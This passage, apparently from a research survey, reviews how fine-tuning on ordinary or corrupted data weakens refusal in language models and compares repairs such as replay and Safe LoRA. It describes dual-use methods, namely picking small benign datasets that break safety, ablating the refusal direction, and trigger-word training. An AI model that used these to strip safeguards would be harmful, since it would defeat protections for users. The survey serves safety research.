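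*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results. After training on Dolly, the ASR on a standard set of harmful requests was 63.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 49.0% for Phi-3-3B. However, Orca, another ordinary dataset, built from GPT-4's explanations, had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's ASR was 0.0% after 15,000 Orca examples and 0.2% after 50,000, compared with 16.0% after Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca. Orca resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than the other two did, but the similarity score was only 0.013, and Kim and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the difference.

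### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the damage to training settings. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. The batch size is the number of examples the program averages over before each step. With gradient accumulation, the program combines several batches before each step, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. An epoch is one pass through the data. One epoch of Dolly, which has about 14,400 examples, takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16 and about 56 with a batch size of 256.

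The researchers fine-tuned three models on Dolly with standard settings and again with the best settings they could find.

| Model | Settings | ASR, plain requests | ASR, disguised requests | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B | Standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9 |
| Phi-3-3B | Tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6 |
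| Llama-2-7B | Standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all tended to reduce the ASR. Kim and colleagues report the Llama-3.2-1B results only as plots, which also show more accumulation lowering the ASR while the model stayed about as useful.

The improvement is large on plain requests, especially for the two small models, but much smaller on requests disguised to get past refusal. The score on harmless prompts fell by 5 to 9 points. The tuned settings came from trial and error, so a developer who never tests refusal has no particular reason to choose them.

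The table has no row for the models as released, but Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3B probably refused nearly all the plain requests at the start, since they ended with ASRs of only 3.1% and 1.5% when the researchers kept a running average of the weights during training. The measure is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues say a judge model produced these scores, but the Llama-2 figures for plain requests match ones they report elsewhere from keyword search. That column may therefore show harmful compliance.

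Kim and colleagues think small training steps matter so much because refusal survives only in a narrow region around the released weights, while general ability survives in a wider one. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights. The model's usefulness declined only slowly up to the level of noise that removed refusal. Large training steps could also carry the weights out of the narrow region.

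The evidence conflicts on how the number of training steps affects safety. Kim and colleagues found that at a high learning rate, the ASR stayed high however many epochs they ran, while at a lower rate, further epochs reduced it from 15.6% to 8.6%. But in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that longer training made the model less safe. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples for ten epochs and tracked a safety score from a separate model. The score fell slowly at first, from about 5 to 4, and then sharply to below 1. More data also lowered the final score, from 3.8 after 3,000 Alpaca examples to −0.3 after 50,000. Their learning rate was low, so a low rate doesn't guarantee safety.

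The fine-tuning method matters too. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Dolly, its ASR was 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. This may partly explain why Paramkusham, who used LoRA, found so little damage, but it can't be the whole reason, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used LoRA.

### Finding the harmless examples that do most damage

Some examples in an ordinary dataset damage refusal much more than others, and researchers have tried several ways to pick them out before training. Most rely on the gradient, the list of numbers that tells the training program how a small change in each weight would affect the error on an example. Write *g*(*z*) for the gradient of example *z*. One training step on *z*, at learning rate *η*, changes the error *ℓ* on some other example *z*′ by approximately

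$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\; g(z') \cdot g(z)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, training on *z* also makes the answer in *z*′ more likely.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) select harmless examples that resemble harmful data. They use a few harmful and a few safe examples as references, and choose harmless examples whose gradients point the same way as those of the harmful references and away from those of the safe ones. A second version compares the model's internal states instead of gradients.

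Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, score examples without using reference examples. They take the dot product of each example's gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. The score is high for outliers, examples that would change the weights unusually strongly because the model assigns their answers a low probability.

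Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure drift towards a harmful model. They train one copy of the model on harmful data and another to be safer, and record the direction in which each copy's weights moved. A training example scores high if training on it would move the weights towards the harmful copy and away from the safe one. Suppose a model had only two weights, with a harmful direction of (1, 0) and a safe direction of (0, 1). An example that moves the weights by (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4, and one that moves them by (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The real score adds up these differences over all the weight matrices that LoRA adapts.

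The drift idea came from observing ordinary fine-tuning. During training on Dolly or Alpaca, the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. Most of this movement came before the collapse in safety described above, which suggests that a model can drift to some extent before its refusals fail.

### How much damage the selected examples do

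Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples chosen in different ways and tested the models with the same harmful requests and GPT-4 ratings as Qi and colleagues. The released model averaged 1.18 out of 5, and a model trained on 100 openly harmful examples averaged 3.55.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
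| 100 examples chosen by similarity | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 examples chosen as outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

A hundred well-chosen harmless examples therefore did about as much damage as a hundred harmful ones, and much more than the full dataset that contained them. In a mixture of about 2,000 examples, replacing just 1% with outliers noticeably raised the harm score. Outliers chosen with Llama-2-7B also damaged the safety of models from other families and of Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Lower learning rates reduced the harm, as in the work on training settings.

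The outlier score at first favoured very short answers, which made up over 90% of its selection. When Guan and colleagues trained the model on random examples with answers of only a few tokens, it also complied with harmful requests, but its replies were often too short to be very useful. They then adjusted the score to favour longer answers, and the table uses the adjusted version. Brevity may also explain part of the effect of Tan and colleagues' attack, which used one-word answers, although most of their models' answers remained safe without the trigger.

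Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether each scoring method could rank a whole dataset, which is harder than finding only its worst examples. They used each method to sort the data into five groups of 1,000 examples, from most to least risky, and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives the ASR for the models trained on the riskiest and safest groups from Dolly.

| Model | Similarity (gradients) | Outlier score | Drift score |
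|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% / 15.6% | 48.4% / 20.9% | 71.3% / 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% / 16.9% | 22.9% / 27.6% | 79.8% / 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4% / 11.8% | 3.5% / 1.6% | 45.3% / 0.4% |

The drift score separates the groups well in all three models. Across models, datasets and two choices of harmful direction, the ASR fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 cases. The scores also worked for larger models. The researchers used Qwen3-8B to rank the Dolly data, then trained larger Qwen models on the groups. From the riskiest group to the safest, the ASR fell from 55.1% to 7.1% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 28.9% to 2.0% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

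The two studies got different results with the outlier score on Llama-2-7B and Dolly. Guan and colleagues used full fine-tuning on 100 examples and found severe damage, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA on 1,000 examples and found almost none. Both results can be right, because Guan and colleagues also found that harm peaked at 50 to 100 outliers and fell as they added more.

A ready-made model that rates how safe a text is did unexpectedly well. The ASRs of its riskiest and safest groups differed by 43.8 points on average, compared with 49.9 for the drift score, though it seldom ranked the groups in between correctly. This suggests that some of the most damaging "harmless" examples are probably a little less innocent than the rest, and that the reasons they do damage are not visible only in the gradients.

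None of the models in these selection experiments was small. Researchers can also design very small harmless datasets that remove much of a model's refusal. Kim and colleagues confirmed this with ten examples that took Llama-2-7B to 45.8%, though tuned settings reduced this to zero.

### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. A developer might reasonably train a model to answer them. The model could learn that those particular requests are fine, or learn to refuse less in general.

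Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied when the second outcome occurs. They used a program to reword 1,000 ordinary instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of its reworded instructions before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards. They then gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

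| Model | Ordinary data | Reworded data | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |

Training on the reworded data raised the harm score in all three models, two of them small, but by much less than training on harmful answers did. The effect looks worse when measured by a keyword search for phrases of refusal. In a longer run, Llama-3.2-3B answered 94% of harmful requests without such a phrase, compared with 4% after training on ordinary data. Its average harm score was still only 2.47, so many of those answers must have been evasive, vague or useless. The model had largely stopped refusing, but it was less harmful than one trained to help with dangerous requests.

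Making a model refuse harmless prompts and then training it to answer them is not always enough to weaken its refusal of harmful ones. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Wang, Hu and colleagues inserted words that tend to set off refusals at the start or end of ordinary instructions, or scattered them through the text. The first figure in each pair in the table is the share of these harmless instructions that the model refused before fine-tuning, and the second is its harmful compliance afterwards.

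| Position of the inserted words | One word | Four words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% / 13% | 100% / 17% |
| End | 72% / 9% | 94% / 5% |
| Scattered | 33% / 11% | 91% / 69% |

Four words at the end and four scattered words caused almost the same number of refusals before training, but only training on the scattered words did much to weaken refusal. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore words that always appear in the same place while keeping its other refusals intact, but when the words can appear anywhere, the easiest way to fit the answers is to refuse less. Each cell comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

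A triggered attack can leave refusals intact when the trigger is absent, because the model learns to link the change to a narrow cue. Noisy and ordinary data contain no reliable cue, so refusal weakens across a wider range of prompts.

Fine-tuning also did more harm when the model had initially refused more of the training instructions. Wang, Hu and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 instructions, of which Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. After training on each version with identical answers, the harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Training on the original wording gave a score of 1.00.

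A developer is unlikely to reproduce the full effect by accident, because nearly all the data must be reworded examples. When half of a 1,000-example set was reworded and the rest was ordinary, Llama-3.2-3B's harmful compliance was 15%. It rose to 30% when 70% of the examples were reworded and to 72% when 90% were. Yet adding 2,000 dialogue summaries to 1,000 reworded examples left harmful compliance at 96%, though only a third of the data was then reworded. Adding 2,000 mathematics problems instead lowered it to 56%. Perhaps ordinary instructions help because they resemble the reworded ones and give the model a contrast, as the matching clean data did for Clarke and colleagues. But the half-reworded set also contained only 500 reworded examples rather than 1,000, which could be the simpler explanation.

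Two controls support the account only in part. Rewording the instructions without aiming for refusal raised the 3-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance to 16%, far below 94%, so paraphrasing alone is not responsible. The researchers also paired the reworded instructions with refusals, which should have left safety intact. Harmful compliance fell to zero, but one resulting model also refused every harmless request and the other refused two-thirds of them, so this result can't establish whether the explanation is right.

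### Garbled, mismatched and false answers

The experiments so far used correct or at least sensible answers. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) deliberately corrupted the answers in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of 11,265 training examples drawn from Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned 23 models from six families, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned chat models and eleven were base models.

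The researchers corrupted answers in four ways: they reversed the characters, reversed the order of the words, substituted the answer to another question, or had a language model write a false answer in the right format. They tried both kinds of reversal on all 23 models and the other two corruptions only on the 12 chat models, which made 280 fine-tuned models in total. Another language model then marked the fine-tuned models' answers to 2,018 new questions for accuracy and for imitation of the corrupted pattern. The examples in the table are made-up answers to the question "How long does this loaf take to bake?"

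| Corruption | Example | Imitation of the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About forty minutes | – | 42% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Reversed characters | setunim ytrof tuobA | Nearly 100% from 25% corruption | Near 0% from 25% corruption |
| Reversed words | minutes forty About | Nearly 100% from 25% corruption | About 45% at 25% corruption, then lower |
| Irrelevant answer | The train leaves at noon | Rises slowly, nearly complete only at 100% | About 80% at first, 0% at 100% |
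| False answer | About four seconds | Levels off at about 70% | About 25% even at high corruption |

Reversing characters did the most damage, and larger models were not protected. A common word is often a single token, but spelled backwards it breaks into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. Two models avoided a full collapse at 25% corruption, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B (47.0% accuracy) and the chat version of OLMo-2-1B (25.2%), but both collapsed at higher levels.

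The scoring may exaggerate the collapse. The researchers reversed the answers from models trained on reversed text before scoring them, which would have turned any normally written answer into nonsense. The high imitation scores suggest that such answers were uncommon, but can't rule them out.

Models learned to give irrelevant answers much more slowly than false ones. Even with three-quarters of the training answers mismatched, their answers still related to the question. This makes sense because the only rule a model could learn from mismatched examples is to ignore the question, and every correct example trains the model against doing so. False answers follow a different rule, which is to keep the format and contradict the content, and many models learned it at 25% corruption.

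Larger models more readily learned to give false answers, most clearly in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". Phi-4-mini, the most accurate model before fine-tuning, lost the most accuracy, while the weak SmolLM2 models had the most trouble learning the pattern.

The imitation result is more convincing than the loss of accuracy. Phi-4-mini started at 96.6% and the smallest Gemma at 42.1%, so Phi-4-mini could lose far more accuracy. Imitation scores don't have this problem, but they partly measure skill, because a model that knows the right answer can more easily contradict it in a plausible way. The finding also rests on only 12 chat models, with at most three sizes per family. For reversed words, size sometimes helped. At 25% corruption, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had 19.6% accuracy and the largest had 51.2%, while the Gemma models showed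 no regular trend.

Scaria and colleagues measured accuracy and imitation of the pattern, not refusal. A model that learns to give false answers to ordinary questions may still refuse harmful ones, and the evidence from other research is mixed. Answers to which a model assigns very low probability produce large gradients, and Guan and colleagues found that examples with large gradients damage refusal. But the condition for damage in *Safety Offset Learning* was training the model to answer requests it would have refused, and training it to give a wrong answer to a question about baking bread doesn't meet that condition.

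There is little direct evidence on refusal. Paramkusham provides a partial test by repeating the medical, legal and financial training with altered data. In about 60% of examples, a program added a misleading or contradictory statement to the question, and in some it also shuffled the answer options. The target answers stayed correct except in one of the two financial sources, where the program changed the labels. When the financial data was altered rather than clean, harmful compliance after training rose from 11.2% to 15.3% in Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 4.3% to 3.3% in Gemma-2 2B. With altered medical data, it fell in both models, from 11.8% to 7.0% in Gemma and from 13.3% to 12.0% in Llama. The altered data had no consistent effect, but few of the answers were wrong and none were garbled.

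## What changes inside the model, and what repairs it

A fine-tuned model may start answering harmful requests because it has forgotten which requests are harmful, so its internal states no longer differ between harmful and harmless ones. Or the states may still differ, but the difference no longer leads to a refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause in 2023 but did not test it. Refusal rates can't be used to tell these cases apart, because both kinds of model give the same answers. To repair a model that has forgotten, it must be taught again which requests are harmful, while the other kind needs only a restored link between its internal states and how it begins its answer.

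### The refusal direction and shallow alignment

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer adjusts in turn. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden states for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

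$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is the refusal direction, *r*, which controls refusal as well as correlating with it. When the researchers removed the component of each hidden state along *r*, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely lost the ability to refuse. When they added *r* instead, the models refused harmless instructions.

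Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals made because the request was unsafe, the model lacked an ability or the question was too vague. Each set had its own direction, though those for safety and content policy resembled one another. Pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests meant also refusing more harmless ones.

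Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This idea is known as shallow alignment. A refusal tends to open with a stock apology, and the rest follows from it. Ordinary fine-tuning data train a model to open with the answer itself, so a small change at the start could be enough to undo refusal. The one-word answers of Tan and colleagues also act on the start of the answer. However, the first tokens can't fully explain refusal, since the models of Kong and colleagues often began by agreeing and then refused anyway.

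### Which harmless data weakened refusal in 138 models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of the two hypotheses. They fine-tuned seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on each of five harmless datasets, using LoRA and 1,600 examples per run. Three runs per combination gave 105 fine-tuned models. They added 15 by repeating the procedure on an eighth model, a mixture of experts that uses only part of its weights for each token, and 18 more by applying full fine-tuning to two of the models on three of the datasets.

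Two judge models labelled the answers to 288 harmful requests. The researchers counted a lecture or a safe alternative as harmless, and treated refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Refusal weakened by that standard in 84 of the 138 models.

Instruction-style datasets, in which varied requests receive written answers, weakened refusal much more than task-style ones. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming requests, in 15. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. Training on the two task-style sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), hardly changed harmful compliance, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. Paramkusham's specialist data may have done little damage for a similar reason. Runs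 that were identical except for their random seed differed by up to 26 points, so the dataset alone does not determine the outcome.

### What the probes found

Cao and colleagues then looked inside each model for the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, using probes, which are simple classifiers that turn a hidden state into a score. They trained the probes on the aligned model, with 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and applied them unchanged to every fine-tuned version. This is a stricter test than training new probes on each version, because it shows whether the information is still there in the same form, not only whether it is somewhere in the hidden state.

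The researchers read the hidden states at two points. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. A few fixed tokens then mark the start of the assistant's turn. The second point is the last of these, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

At the request's last token, the frozen probe worked as well in the fine-tuned models as in the originals. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning had made the models forget which requests are harmful, the probe's performance should have dropped most in the most compliant models, but it did not drop in them.

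Just before the answer, the picture was different. The probe still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but the two groups had moved closer together. The AUROC is a poor measure of this because it stays near 1 until the groups overlap. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured the separation, the gap between the two mean scores divided by their spread:

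$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

A model's retention is its *d*′ after fine-tuning divided by the *d*′ of the aligned model. The median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models whose refusal had survived. Where refusal had weakened, the gap shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a median factor of 1.30. Dividing these medians gives 0.53 / 1.30 = 0.41, which differs from the reported 0.38 because the median of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the medians.

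An example with invented scores shows how a model can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones while the original threshold misses many of the harmful ones. Suppose that in the aligned model, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 10, with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 5. After fine-tuning, the harmful requests average 5.3 and the spread is 1.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 41% of harmful requests now fall below the threshold and practically no harmless ones rise above it. A harmful request still outscores a harmless one 99.8% of the time. The real models behaved similarly. At the original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this point and never flagged a harmless one.

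Models that lost more separation also tended to lose more refusal. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. At the request's last token, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, at 0.16. Retention is useful only for comparing versions of the same model. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B that had lost almost no refusal retained less separation than versions of Qwen3-32B that had lost more refusal.

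The same pattern held for individual requests. On a scale where the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median score of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The aligned model's scores poorly predicted which requests would be answered, so fine-tuning did not simply make the model answer those that had been borderline from the start. The score indicates only a tendency, since one harmful request fell to 0.30 and was still refused.

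The internal change also came early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had dropped to 0.50 after an eighth of the training, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

### How far the probe results go

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement in several ways. The table gives median retention, first for models whose refusal weakened and then for those that kept it.

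| Test | At the request's last token | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Requests from other collections | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

A retrained probe recovers nearly half of the lost separation, so fine-tuning rearranges some of the information and removes some of it. The last row is a control that measures information about length. Fine-tuning also disturbs this information just before the answer, as expected, because every training example changes how the model computes the first token there. But the harmfulness score falls more than the length score where refusal weakened, and less where refusal survived.

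The row for other collections fits least well with the claim that nothing is forgotten. In the main test, the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe can use differences in style to tell them apart. On requests from these other collections, the probe was weaker even in the aligned models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests, and fine-tuning that weakened refusal reduced its separation at the request's last token by about a sixth. Fine-tuning may therefore somewhat blur the distinction between harmful and harmless requests at that token, though far less than just before the answer.

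The correlation of −0.87 may also be weak evidence about the cause, because just before the answer the probe seems to measure the model's inclination to refuse more than the content of the request. At that point it flagged 47% to 83% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, compared with 1% to 6% at the end of the request. If it does mainly measure the inclination to refuse, its reading is bound to fall when refusal falls. The separation that survives at the end of the request is more informative.

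Even that separation shows only that the information is available to the model. The model may not use it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They also tested no model with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so small language models might forget more than these did.

### The routing account

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *When Safety Routing Breaks* and reached a similar conclusion. They think a model learns to represent harmful content before safety training, which only adds a route from those representations to a refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning then damages the route but leaves the representations intact.

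Their main evidence concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each of *N* harmful requests, let *g* be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. The Fisher matrix averages the products of these gradients:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

Its largest eigenvalue, which the researchers call sharpness, measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. For example, in a model with two weights, two requests with gradients (3, 0) and (3, 1) give eigenvalues of about 9.26 and 0.24. The larger eigenvalue is 97% of their total, and a small step in its direction would affect both refusals.

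In Llama-3.1-8B, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions, so refusals depend on fewer directions than science answers do. Extra safety training made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in the last layer rose again, by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science answers.

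The behaviour changed in the same lopsided way. Those 100 examples raised the ASR of the released Llama model from 6.2% to 75.4%, while a version trained on science questions lost 13.5 points of accuracy. Choosing the 100 examples least similar to harmful data lowered the ASR only to 52.7%. With LoRA, the ASR was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Guan and colleagues had found almost no harm from 100 random examples, but they used an older model and different training settings.

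To locate the change, Guo and colleagues copied hidden states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. This result was almost guaranteed, because a model computes its next token directly from the final state, so copying that state copies the prediction. It does not show that the damage began in the last layer, and in five of Cao and colleagues' eight models the change was visible by the middle layers. The scores at each layer are more informative. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

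### Harmful data displace the refusal geometry

Both of these studies used harmless data, whereas *RefusalGuard* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. It describes refusal as a cone, a region spanned by several directions, and measures drift as how far the span of those directions turns. With one direction, the drift is 1 − |cos *θ*|, where *θ* is the angle between the old and new directions, so a turn of 60 degrees gives a drift of 0.5. As training continued, harmful requests activated the original cone less, the cone turned away from its starting position, and the ASR rose as both changes grew.

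The paper also tests whether this movement has a causal effect by blocking it. Its method freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the hidden states, with a penalty on any part of an edit that falls within the refusal directions. After training on the ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had an ASR of 3% or less on three test sets, compared with 68% to 75% under plain LoRA. This is better evidence than a probe can give that movement in the refusal directions has a causal effect. However, the method lowered accuracy on the new tasks, for instance to 67% from 76% on mathematics problems for Llama.

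A model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally at the end of the request, even after its refusal directions have shifted. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmful requests with compliant answers left the harmfulness signal at that position almost unchanged.

### Ten refusals, or one apology

If a model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a few safety examples should be enough to restore refusal. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 ordinary examples, then brought the ASR of both back to zero with ten safety examples. Fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They also made the fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with an apology, without changing any weights. This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with a little extra safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one with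 more.

Guo and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge about safety must have survived, because an apology contains none. But a model that has begun to apologise may keep refusing whatever the request was, because refusals usually follow apologies. The result supports the idea that alignment is shallow, but showing that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones would require testing it on harmless requests too. It is also unclear whether the model can tell them apart after the repair with ten examples. Its accuracy on standard tests mostly held up, which rules out blanket refusal, but exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests that do.

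### Repairs that treat the problem as forgetting

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis. It treats safety as a first task and the user's data as a second, and borrows methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on successive tasks without it losing the earlier ones. The results still help distinguish the two accounts, because the methods preserve different things.

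Elastic weight consolidation protects individual weights. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

where *Fᵢ* estimates how much weight *i* matters for safety. Learning without forgetting instead keeps the model's last hidden states on the user's own prompts close to what they were before, and needs no safety data. Dark experience replay mixes in stored harmful requests and trains the model to reproduce its former output scores for them.

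On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on mathematics problems gave an ASR of 66.0%. Protecting the weights lowered it only to 44.8%, while preserving the last hidden states, from which the model computes its output, lowered it to 2.7%, and replay lowered it to 0.5%. The success of replay fits either hypothesis, since replay would both refresh a lost distinction between harmful and harmless requests and repair a broken route to refusal. The success of preserving the hidden states is harder to explain as a cure for forgetting what is harmful, because that method never showed the model a harmful request.

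The starting ASR of 66.0% conflicts with Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on mathematics problems usually does little damage. The reason may be that Alssum and colleagues safety-trained base models themselves, with 10,000 examples, instead of using released chat models. That training may have been easier to undo.

Some of the repaired models also refused too much. When the training data included harmful examples, models trained with replay refused up to 16.1% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Preserving hidden states kept that figure at 3% or below, but the method failed when 20% of the examples were harmful, with an ASR of 55.6%. Replay held the ASR to 4.8% even when 30% were harmful.

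### Restricting the update

Other repairs aim to keep fine-tuning from changing the weights that matter for safety. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed module, calculated from safety data, that confines LoRA's changes to directions that should leave safety features alone. Safe LoRA is applied after training. It uses the difference between the base model's weights and the aligned model's as the safety direction, and projects LoRA changes onto that direction if they stray too far from it.

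In their survey, Li, Liu and colleagues tested SaLoRA on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After plain LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, both models still refused at least 95% of harmful requests, so there was nothing to repair. By contrast, Alpaca had weakened refusal in all of Cao and colleagues' larger models. When the training data included 250 harmful examples, SaLoRA reduced harmful compliance by only 12 percentage points in Llama and 6 in Qwen, and compliance remained well above 80% in both.

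Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured how Safe LoRA affects safety and accuracy when models are fine-tuned on harmless data. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers 11.2% of the time with LoRA and 7.2% with the most accurate Safe LoRA version, but its accuracy fell from 35.8% to 32.7%. On science questions, the harm rate fell from 10.8% to 8.3% and accuracy fell by 8 points. With Safe LoRA, Qwen3-4B became both safer and more accurate on mathematics.

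The largest apparent gain in that study is doubtful. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's harm rate was 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA. But the LoRA model had learned to answer even harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model often labelled those letters unsafe, so much of the harm that Safe LoRA appeared to remove may have been meaningless answers.

### Scoring the data before training

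A developer can also leave the training procedure alone and remove damaging examples. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by its expected effect on the first token of an answer to a harmful request. Let *S* be the model's raw score for a token that typically opens a refusal, minus its score for one that typically opens agreement. With *g*(*x*) as the update gradient for example *x*, the example's score is

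$$\text{score}(x) = g(x)\cdot \nabla S$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to *g*(*x*), so an example with a high score would make refusal less likely. The calculation needs only one harmful request as a reference. The researchers remove the highest-scoring examples and fine-tune on the rest.

When 100 of the 1,100 fine-tuning examples were harmful, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% without the filter and 1% with it, and it did the intended task equally well in both cases. The filter also cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 75% to 1% with 100 examples that contained nothing openly harmful but altered the model's identity. Finding so much information about future damage in one token is good evidence for shallow alignment.

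The next table compares the results for small models. Lisa, which appears in it three times, alternates between training on the user's data and on safety data.

| Small model | Repair | Harmful examples in the data | Harmful answers, no repair | Harmful answers, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Replay | Not stated | 78.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Preserved hidden states | Not stated | 78.8% | 11.1% |
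| Gemma-2-2B | Lisa | Not stated | 78.8% | 0.6% |
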